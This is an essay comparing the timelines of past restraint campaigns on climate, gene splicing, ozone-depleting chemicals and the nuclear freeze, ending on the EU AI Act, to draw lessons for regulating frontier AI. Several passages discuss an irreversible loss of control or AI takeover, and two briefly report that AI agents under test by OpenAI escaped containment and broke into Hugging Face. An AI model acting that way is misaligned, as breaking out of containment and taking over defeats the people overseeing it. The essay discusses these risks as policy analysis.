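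The annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November without its main agreement. Oil-producing states blocked any mention of phasing out fossil fuels, according to Prothom Alo's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31*, and the European Union, Panama and other countries refused a text that left fossil fuels out. Turkish officials instead said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Delegates settled 36 narrower items, including rules for carbon markets.

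The conference works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement among nearly 200. Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) notes that earlier conferences have also ended without a final declaration. Greenpeace's head of delegation told the Mail & Guardian, in *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), that campaigners had stopped a bad deal but that leaving without a deal was still a failure. Some governments have started to work outside the process, and in April about 60 countries attended a separate conference on phasing out fossil fuels.

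Of the four dates, the climate campaign has a warning in 1988 and a first binding international rule in 2005, but no main restraint. The closest thing to a measured effect is that growth in total CO2 emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the decade ending in 2015 to 0.3% a year in the decade ending in 2025.

### What campaigners did and what cheap solar did

If emissions had kept growing at 1.7% a year after 2015, they would have reached about 49 billion tonnes in 2025, about 15% above their actual level. That gap is an upper limit on the combined effect of climate policy and clean technology, because it also reflects slower deforestation and changes in the world economy.

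Much of the gap is due to technology. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* reports that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023. The research firm BloombergNEF put the price of lithium-ion battery packs at more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about $115 in 2024. China accounts for half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid, and Western campaigners had little influence there. China also makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate practitioner who compares the two movements.

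Campaigners still helped lower prices. In 2000 a German government that included the Green Party guaranteed solar producers a high fixed price for 20 years. German households paid for the panels while they were expensive, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, which lowered costs for everyone. The movement's most valuable contribution may have been creating early demand for a technology that later sold on price. Nobody can divide the credit exactly, but the slowdown began only after solar power became cheap, so campaigning without cheap technology seems to have achieved little worldwide in its first 25 years.

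### Harm that adds up and harm that happens once

A slow campaign on climate still has value because the damage accumulates. CO2 stays in the air for centuries, and warming is roughly proportional to the total ever emitted:

$$\Delta T \approx \kappa E$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the warming, $E$ is all the CO2 that people have emitted, and $\kappa$ is about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, the IPCC's best estimate. One year of emissions at the present rate adds about 0.02°C. If the world stopped emitting CO2 ten years late, the delay would add about 0.2°C, but each tonne prevented afterwards would avoid almost as much warming as a tonne prevented at the start. The slowdown since 2015 has made only a modest difference so far, avoiding at most about 34 billion tonnes, or 0.015°C.

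Partial wins lose value if the aim is to meet a fixed target. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, the climate activist Bill McKibben contrasted climate with health care, where he thought partial progress helped. He called climate a "time-limited" problem, on which a small carbon price would achieve less than it would have one or two decades earlier. Some damage, such as the loss of an ice sheet, cannot be undone on any human timescale. Partial wins are still worth having, though, because two degrees of warming is better than three.

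Some AI harms would build up in the same way. If AI displaces office workers over ten years, a law that funds retraining in the sixth year comes too late for many people but still helps the rest. A rule that stops half of all scams is also useful whenever it starts, since each scam has its own victims. However, misuse is only partly cumulative. Once a company publishes a model that anyone can download, no later rule can recall the copies. A single attack with an engineered pathogen could do most of its damage before anyone passed a law.

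An irreversible loss of control over AI would be the clearest exception, because rules adopted the following year would be worthless. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* treats this as the one real threshold among AI risks, but says it cannot serve as a target because nobody knows where it lies. The essay also allows that a sudden leap in capability could let AI systems take over before people realised a takeover was imminent. People who hold that view think a campaign that finishes late has failed.

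*Notes from the other existential risk* is more doubtful about sharp thresholds, suggesting that there may be no identifiable point at which AI turns from safe to dangerous overnight. The author regrets that climate campaigners let people see 1.5°C as such a point, when the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the movement had to explain hastily that it hadn't lost.

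The value of a late rule against a one-time catastrophe depends on how the risk is spread over time. If, for illustration, the chance of losing control of AI is 5% a year for ten years, the chance over the decade is about 40%. A rule that halves the yearly risk reduces that to 22% if it begins at the start and to 32% if it begins after five years, so the late rule still provides nearly half the benefit. But if all of the danger falls in year four, because one particular system becomes dangerous then, the late rule provides no benefit. People who disagree about AI deadlines largely disagree about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

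### What climate campaigners advise

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends the kind of long-term effort that produced the 2022 act: building organisations and relationships before the final policy is clear, uniting people who worry about different harms, and winning early victories, even small ones. This advice rests on the essay's 2023 forecast that the disruption of the next few years would resemble problems society already knew how to handle, and that the really serious risks would come later. The essay concedes that if AI moves much faster than climate change, safety work must speed up too, or regulation must slow AI down.

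*Notes from the other existential risk* recommends that campaigners prefer preparations that help under any forecast of AI progress, including adaptation, which means reducing the damage from whatever AI systems appear. Climate activists long treated adaptation as surrender, and in 1992 Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness". The paper also advises against giving up on China, which contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen climate talks but now installs more renewable capacity than the rest of the world combined.

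The essay also warns against leading with catastrophe, because years of frightening climate messages produced denial and helplessness. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people named job loss as a concern and 27% named AI that escapes control. This advice has a drawback for people who mainly fear an AI takeover, because a movement built on jobs may demand rules that do nothing about that risk.

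The essay also argues that a disaster alone will not bring about change. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As with hurricanes and floods, the coverage began with shock and turned to reassurance before the news moved on to other stories. Citing the writer Roman Krznaric, the essay argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas at the same time, and that AI campaigners have plenty of ideas but lack a broad movement.

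According to both essays, AI should be an easier problem than climate change in some respects. Billions of people emit CO2, whereas only a handful of companies and perhaps one or two dozen states matter for frontier AI. Safety measures would cost very little next to the trillions needed to rebuild the energy system, and many people inside the AI industry admit that the risks are serious. Planning disputes and slow permits, which now mostly hold up clean energy projects, would help AI campaigners by slowing data centres.

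Other differences make AI risks harder to address. Scientists can measure warming far more precisely than anyone can measure AI risk, and they had decades to build the consensus that reassured policymakers. AI companies, unlike fossil fuel companies, promise to cure cancer. The most serious difference is cost. Clean power spread in countries with weak climate policies because it became cheaper than fossil fuels, but *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI.

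## Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

In the summer of 1974, scientists issued two warnings. On 28 June, two chemists in California argued that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. On 26 July, eleven biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that joined genes from different species. Both technologies were restricted much sooner than cigarettes or fossil fuels. Biologists stopped the experiments at once, and federal rules followed within two years. The chemists' warning led to an American ban on most uses of the gases in spray cans in under four years, and to a worldwide treaty after 13.

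### The halt on gene splicing

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. In the early 1970s they learned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the foreign genes each time it divides. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so altered bacteria that escaped a lab might spread. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) dates this worry to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. The course's organiser objected strongly, and Mertz and Berg dropped the plan.

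Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, also in California, showed that genes spliced in a test tube would multiply in bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that other scientists soon wrote asking for the materials, some for the kind of experiment Berg had given up. In April 1974 a committee Berg chaired for the National Academy of Sciences agreed to ask for a public halt.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer only two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for care in work that joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They conceded that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH),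 the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year, so the halt had a foreseeable end.

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, most participants wanted the work to resume with barriers matched to the estimated risk. Some barriers were physical, from lab coats for the lowest-risk work to airlocks and compulsory showers for the highest. Others were biological, such as bacterial strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Participants continued to defer the most dangerous work, including the cloning of toxin genes. They agreed that safety standards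 should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved.

The NIH released detailed guidelines based on these principles on 23 June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces how quickly it then relaxed them. A general revision took effect in December 1978. In January 1980 the NIH eased the rules for the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. Some scientists wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory, in a lighter form, for institutions with NIH funding. Berg and Singer (1995) noted in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

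### Why the biologists complied

Every scientist observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, though many protested. The field was small, and its members depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory, for instance, supplied the enzyme that cut the DNA. The NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its later guidelines. Complying also required little sacrifice, since it meant postponing two types of experiment for seven months.

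Scientists also feared that others would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. According to Quartz, one speaker at Asilomar warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and legislation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six somewhat comparable cases in the history of technology. It concluded that self-governance is more likely when the field is small, the risk is obvious, the government seems ready to step in, and gatekeepers such as scientific journals support it.

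Some commercial money was at stake in 1974, though not much. Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, and in November, during the halt, Stanford filed a patent application on their technique. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in April 1976, and it soon had $100,000 in venture capital.

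Compliance became less reliable as the money arrived. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, his colleagues kept working with the results, which they eventually destroyed. The university investigated only after a rumour spread. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines treated as safer than a natural one. Yi's account suggests that a halt would have been much harder to keep in 1977, though nobody can be sure.

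### The critics of Asilomar

Asilomar moved fast partly because its organisers kept the agenda small. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of gene splicing. The organisers had decided against inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the participants in an open letter that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation". The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH should not regulate research it also funded.

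Berg and Singer reply that the narrow agenda was deliberate, because the meeting was short and human applications were still speculative. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), Berg adds that the public trusted the process because scientists had raised the alarm about their own work. Both points are fair, and a three-day meeting could hardly have settled who should control human heredity. Excluding weapons seems harder to defend in hindsight. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) regrets that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to prohibit weapons work in its guidelines, reasoning that a 1972 treaty already covered it. By then the Soviet Union, a party to that treaty, was secretly using gene splicing in a large weapons programme.

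Critics also dispute why the rules loosened. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics research, says that scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew, and that Asilomar succeeded "rhetorically while failing substantively". Competition did grow, but Berg counted hundreds of millions of experiments by 2004 with no documented harm to public health. That record would have justified relaxing the rules even if no company had wanted them relaxed.

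Public participation could also be quick. In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard planned to build. The city council then imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. Within about a year of the hearings, the city had an ordinance that banned the riskiest class of research and made the NIH guidelines compulsory (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

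Congress considered 12 bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Private companies therefore had no federal statute to obey. The library says federal agencies compelled them to follow the guidelines, but Johnson, writing at the time, describes their compliance as voluntary.

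Baltimore complained that the Cambridge ordinance forbade work that the NIH allowed, but companies came to see an advantage in it. When the biotechnology firm Biogen was choosing an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge to neighbouring cities partly because the argument there was over and the rules were known. By 2024, 90 communities around Boston had similar regulations, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

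### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone campaign began with a prediction about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers liked because they neither burn nor poison people. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out in the journal *Nature* that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. They drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, which then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

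$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and they were easy to give up. Aerosol sales fell as shoppers switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. In 1975 the company that made Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its products, and Oregon's legislature voted to ban them in spray cans. The National Academy of Sciences endorsed the basic theory in September 1976. In March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols, two months after Sweden announced a similar ban. Manufacturers turned to propane and butane, which cost less. The government acted on a forecast, before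 anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

Then the campaign stalled. Manufacturers had no cheap alternative to CFCs for refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foams and industrial solvents, and many Americans assumed that the spray-can ban had solved the problem. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, shelved a proposal to cap production. The science also seemed less alarming, as the academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes. World production of the two main CFCs, which had dropped after 1974, was rising again by the mid-1980s.

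In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that October ozone levels over their station had fallen about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted such a hole. Two months earlier, governments had signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but not to cutting CFCs. The hole's influence on the next treaty is disputed. Negotiators officially left the hole out of their reasoning because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, though the publicity made inaction harder to defend.

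DuPont's change of position mattered at least as much. The company made roughly half of American CFCs and a quarter of the world's, though they brought in only about 2% of its sales. In September 1986 it came out in support of international limits. An environmental group had sued to make the American government decide on new controls, so DuPont might face domestic rules that its European competitors would escape. A treaty would bind them all and create a market for substitutes, which cost several times as much as CFCs and could not sell without regulation.

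Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten more years, and members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. Later that month a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported losses of ozone over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

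The negotiators had designed the treaty to be tightened. Expert panels must review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Members can then deepen the cuts for any chemical the treaty already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The new schedule binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires each country to ratify an amendment. In London in June 1990, less than three years after signing, members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

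### How fast the two cases really were

| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative warning | July 1974, letter from the academy's committee | September 1976, academy report |
| First binding rule | June 1976, NIH guidelines | March 1978, American aerosol ban |
| Main restraint | June 1976, the same guidelines | September 1987, Montreal Protocol |
| First measured effect | July 1974, scientists stop the experiments | About 1994, chlorine in the lower atmosphere starts to fall |

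The NIH guidelines count as binding only because grant holders who broke them could lose their funding. Under a stricter definition, the first binding rule on recombinant DNA was the Cambridge ordinance of 1977. The measured effect for DNA is a change in conduct, since there was never any harm to reduce.

The main restraint on CFCs came 11 years after the warning, or 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. The treaty looks quick mainly when counted from the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades in the air, and a 2022 UN assessment projected that the Antarctic hole would close around 2066.

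In both cases, restraints that cost little came quickly, based on predictions of harm. Costly restrictions on CFCs in refrigeration and industry came nearly a decade later.

### The same conditions in frontier AI

Frontier AI also has few producers, but they work in at least two rival countries, the United States and China, and have no common funder that could cut them off. The nearest equivalent to NIH funding is the supply of advanced chips, most of which one Taiwanese company makes. A government that controlled access to those chips would have some of the NIH's power over the field, but would be using it against companies and foreign states instead of its own grant holders.

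**Commercial stakes.** AI fails this test most clearly. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a giant chemical company, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides frontier AI. Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work for disputes "beset with economic self-interest", by which he meant those over stem cells and modified crops. AI companies have paused parts of their own work in 2026, but a pause that a company can end when it likes is a much smaller sacrifice than a treaty. DuPont's example is a little more encouraging, because it shows that a company may support rules once it expects to face them anyway and wants its rivals to face them too. For AI, that would first require a credible threat of domestic regulation.

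**Substitutes.** People bought CFCs to keep food cold or to spray deodorant, and other chemicals could do both. Biologists also had a substitute, weakened bacteria that let them continue most of their research. Buyers of frontier AI want capability, which is also the source of the danger. Narrower systems could replace frontier AI for some jobs, such as translation or predicting the shape of proteins. Better containment would be closer to the biologists' solution, but OpenAI's containment did not hold the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

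**Verification.** Monitoring stations can detect CFCs anywhere in the world. In 2018, American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement. A flask of modified bacteria is far easier to hide, as the San Francisco breach showed, and the 1974 halt relied on trust.

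AI lies somewhere between the two. Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of power, but outsiders cannot tell what the chips inside are computing. Judging what a finished model can do is harder still, even from inside a company. A limit on computation would therefore be easier to check than a limit on dangerous abilities.

**Rules that can change** are a matter of drafting, unlike the other four conditions, so this condition appeals to people who want adaptable AI rules. The biologists learned the value of a revision procedure by leaving one out of the 1976 guidelines, and the NIH did not issue a version with one until the end of 1978. The Montreal Protocol's procedure would be much too slow for AI without changes. It schedules reviews every four years, and even at the slower pace that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, the length of task that AI agents can complete would grow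 more than a hundredfold in that time.

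## The nuclear weapons freeze campaign of the 1980s

In April 1980 an American arms researcher, Randall Forsberg, published a four-page proposal to stop the nuclear arms race. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the proposal, but they signed two major arms treaties within about a decade. Historians still disagree about how much the campaign influenced those treaties.

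### From a proposal to a million marchers

In 1979 several American peace groups were campaigning for the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. That December Forsberg told a meeting of activists that if they asked both superpowers to stop together, the great majority of Americans would agree. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" proposed a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, followed by deep reductions. President Johnson had already suggested a freeze in the 1960s, and Senator Mark Hatfield had proposed one on deployment in 1979.

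Forsberg and a colleague drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984, which the historian Lawrence Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Campaigners would win over peace organisations, then large interest groups, then the general public, and only then take the issue into elections. Activists in western Massachusetts, led by Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, did not wait. They collected over 12,000 signatures to put a freeze on the local ballot in November 1980. National leaders were dismayed, because an early defeat could have finished the campaign. The freeze won in 59 of 62 towns. Ronald Reagan, who was promising a military buildup, won the presidency on the same day, and Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities he carried in the region.

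In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. A rally in Central Park followed on 12 June. That autumn the question went to voters in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. The freeze won in nine of the states and lost in only three of the localities.

### Why it grew so quickly

The demand for a freeze was easy to explain. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) contrasts it with most nuclear questions, from the physics to the negotiations, which ordinary people could hardly follow. Because the freeze would apply to both sides, supporters could also answer the charge that they wanted the United States to disarm alone. But its simplicity hid a disagreement. Most people polled favoured a freeze but opposed one that left the Soviet Union ahead, and Reagan's main objection was that the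 proposed freeze would do so.

Forsberg could draw on existing organisations. Three established religious peace groups published the Call with her institute, and other bodies brought in people who had never joined a peace march. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, helped revive Physicians for Social Responsibility. By the end of 1983, according to Wittner, the supporters included 25 national labour unions and every major American religious body except the fundamentalist denominations. Churches and unions already have members who know one another, meeting halls and newsletters.

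Local votes let volunteers gather signatures in their own towns and see a result within months, without waiting for Congress. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and at least one house of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze. These votes were easy to win partly because they committed nobody to anything, since city councils had no control over nuclear weapons.

Frightening news also helped the campaign. The Soviet Union was deploying new SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe, and in December 1979 NATO responded by deciding to place new American missiles there. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan the same month, and the Senate never ratified SALT II, an arms treaty it was already considering. Reagan's officials then talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Maar thinks Reagan's policies explain the surge of 1982. If so, the campaigners contributed by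 having a proposal and a network in place before the fear peaked, which fits Social Change Lab's argument that a shock amplifies groups that already exist. In a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze even though 43% had not heard of the campaign.

### Congress, Star Wars and the 1984 election

The White House took the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and told its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the campaign.

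Other advisers preferred to win over the movement's supporters. Maar, drawing on Reagan Library files, quotes an aide who argued that the administration would never co-opt a significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". In April 1982 Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters he was with them.

Senators Mark Hatfield and Edward Kennedy announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. The House of Representatives passed a version in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but with an added amendment that would cancel the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Even without the amendment, the resolution would only have urged the president to negotiate. Later that month the House voted to release money for testing the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected a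 freeze that October.

Maar blames the campaign's decline partly on its own popularity. Politicians ran for office as supporters of the freeze and then compromised on its content. He also points to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a missile shield that Reagan proposed in March 1983. It gave people who feared nuclear war another remedy to hope for. News coverage of the freeze dwindled after 1983, even though nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, that November.

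The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 of the 50 states. Polls in 1983 had found an average of 72% of Americans in favour and 20% against, but the issue mattered too little to voters to decide the election. Reagan had also made it easier for people who wanted arms talks to vote for him. His campaign strategist Richard Wirthlin considered public fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability", and in January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech endorsing the elimination of all nuclear arms. The freeze campaign shrank, and in 1987 it merged with an older group to form what became Peace Action.

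### The dispute over its effect

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated the missiles that crowds in Western Europe had protested against. The START I treaty of 1991 cut the two countries' long-range arsenals.

Wittner credits public pressure for the Reagan administration's move toward arms control. His best evidence comes from Reagan's own officials, who had little reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence. *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* uses interviews, memoirs and notes of Soviet meetings to trace how the pressure worked. Much of it came through funding, because Congress would not pay for new missiles unless the administration negotiated. McFarlane recalled that winning appropriations "meant that you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". Congress eventually funded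 only 50 MX missiles, a quarter of what the administration wanted by Wittner's count. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's last defence secretary, later said that the difficulty of deploying the MX had tended to drive arms control. The freeze campaign was not solely responsible for that difficulty, since ranchers in Nevada and Utah also opposed having the missile on their land.

Pressure for the INF Treaty came mostly from Europe. In a passage quoted by History News Network, Reagan recalled that his secretary of state wanted early talks partly because support for disarmament was growing in West Germany and its neighbours. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option": NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. One senior arms control official said the administration designed the offer to fail so that deployment could go ahead, although others denied it. But the offer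 was public, and when Gorbachev moved to accept something like it in 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz judged that backing out would be "political dynamite".

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who had organised for the freeze as a student, combined case studies with a statistical analysis of when American governments chose to enter strategic arms talks. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), he found that protest was a significant influence. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), he adds that the Reagan administration had meant to finish its buildup before negotiating, and that the freeze led it to negotiate sooner. Once serious bargaining began, however, protesters had little influence over the details. They could matter again at the end, by helping a president get a treaty through the Senate.

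Cameron (2025) gives some support to the idea that the campaign's influence was limited in *Negotiating Primacy*, a study of how the American and Soviet governments argued over START. He accepts that a public backlash in the early 1980s made Reagan's team recast its case for arms control, but he sees the treaty itself as a victory for Washington's terms over Moscow's.

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, gave the opposite account while running for re-election in 1992: "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." He credited the treaties to military strength, as have historians such as John Lewis Gaddis. The sequence of events partly supports this view. The Soviet Union refused the zero option in 1981, NATO deployed its missiles from late 1983 despite enormous demonstrations, and four years later Moscow signed a treaty that removed both sides' missiles. Had the protesters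 stopped the deployment, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to give up its SS-20s.

A third explanation, a change of leadership in Moscow, also fits this sequence. The American missiles had been arriving for more than a year without producing a deal when Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Gorbachev and two former Soviet officials, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, denied that American military might had intimidated them, though they would have been unlikely to admit it. Wittner argues that the peace movement converted Gorbachev, who met its leaders and took their advice. According to notes of a Politburo meeting in February 1987, he described a key concession as "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". He may have meant that public opinion had persuaded him, or that he saw a chance to win it over.

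Knopf's claim is the best supported of these. The officials' testimony and the fights over the MX both suggest that pressure forced the administration to start talks earlier. The case that the freeze campaign caused the treaties is much weaker, because they also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign, and he took office after the American campaign had peaked. The treaties did not amount to a freeze, either. The Foreign Policy Association's *Reflections 30th Anniversary June 12 Peace Rally* argues that Reagan weakened the movement by embracing disarmament, and that activists then lost sight of their original aim of halting production.

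### How long anything binding took

Counting from the Call of April 1980 separates two speeds that are easy to confuse.

| Event | Time after the Call | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Western Massachusetts votes, November 1980 | 7 months | None |
| Central Park rally, June 1982 | 2 years 2 months | None |
| State ballot measures, by November 1982 | 2 years 7 months | None |
| Congress holds back MX money, December 1982 | 2 years 8 months | Binding, but temporary |
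| House resolution, May 1983 | 3 years 1 month | None |
| INF Treaty signed, December 1987 | 7 years 8 months | Binding once ratified |
| START I signed, July 1991 | 11 years 3 months | Binding once ratified |

The campaign went from a document to mass support in under three years, but in that time it produced almost no binding restraint on nuclear weapons. The exception was Congress's vote to withhold money for the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the freeze campaign with this defeat and says no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapons programme. Congress could act quickly because it already controlled the money, whereas a treaty needed the president, the Senate and a rival government to agree.

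The four dates are hard to assign in this case. Scientists had warned about nuclear weapons since 1945, so the Call is only a stand-in for the authoritative warning. The first binding rule plausibly traceable to the campaign is the MX vote of 1982, and the main restraint is the INF Treaty of 1987. The first measured effect came slightly before the treaty, when the world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986 and then began to fall. Nobody can say how much of that fall the campaign caused.

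### The freeze as a model for AI campaigners

Scholars of AI policy draw heavily on nuclear history but seldom on the freeze campaign. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI and sorted them into early efforts to govern the technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, with no category for protest movements.

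Irreplaceable, a group campaigning to halt frontier AI, has modelled its drive on the freeze movement and used the slogan "Freeze AI Now" for protests in October 2026. Its demand is as short as the nuclear campaign's, and it is also starting from existing organisations. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions.

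The October protesters addressed that demand to Congress, whereas Forsberg asked two governments to stop together. A halt by the United States alone would invite the objection that a rival would carry on, which Forsberg had designed her proposal to avoid. Support for an AI freeze may also be harder to hold, because millions of voters use AI at work, which was not true of nuclear weapons. Irreplaceable also wants its halt soon, but the nuclear campaign, with about 72% of the public behind it, needed three years to get a diluted, non-binding resolution through one chamber of Congress.

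## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union began regulating AI before any mass campaign demanded it. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the AI Act, the world's first comprehensive AI law. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for frontier models until 2 August 2026, five years and three months later. That was fast compared with the American tobacco campaign, but over the same period the length of tasks that the best AI models could complete grew from a few seconds to 16 hours or more.

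### A chapter added halfway through

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, including software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A system with no particular purpose fitted none of the categories. The strongest model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, which few people outside the industry had heard of.

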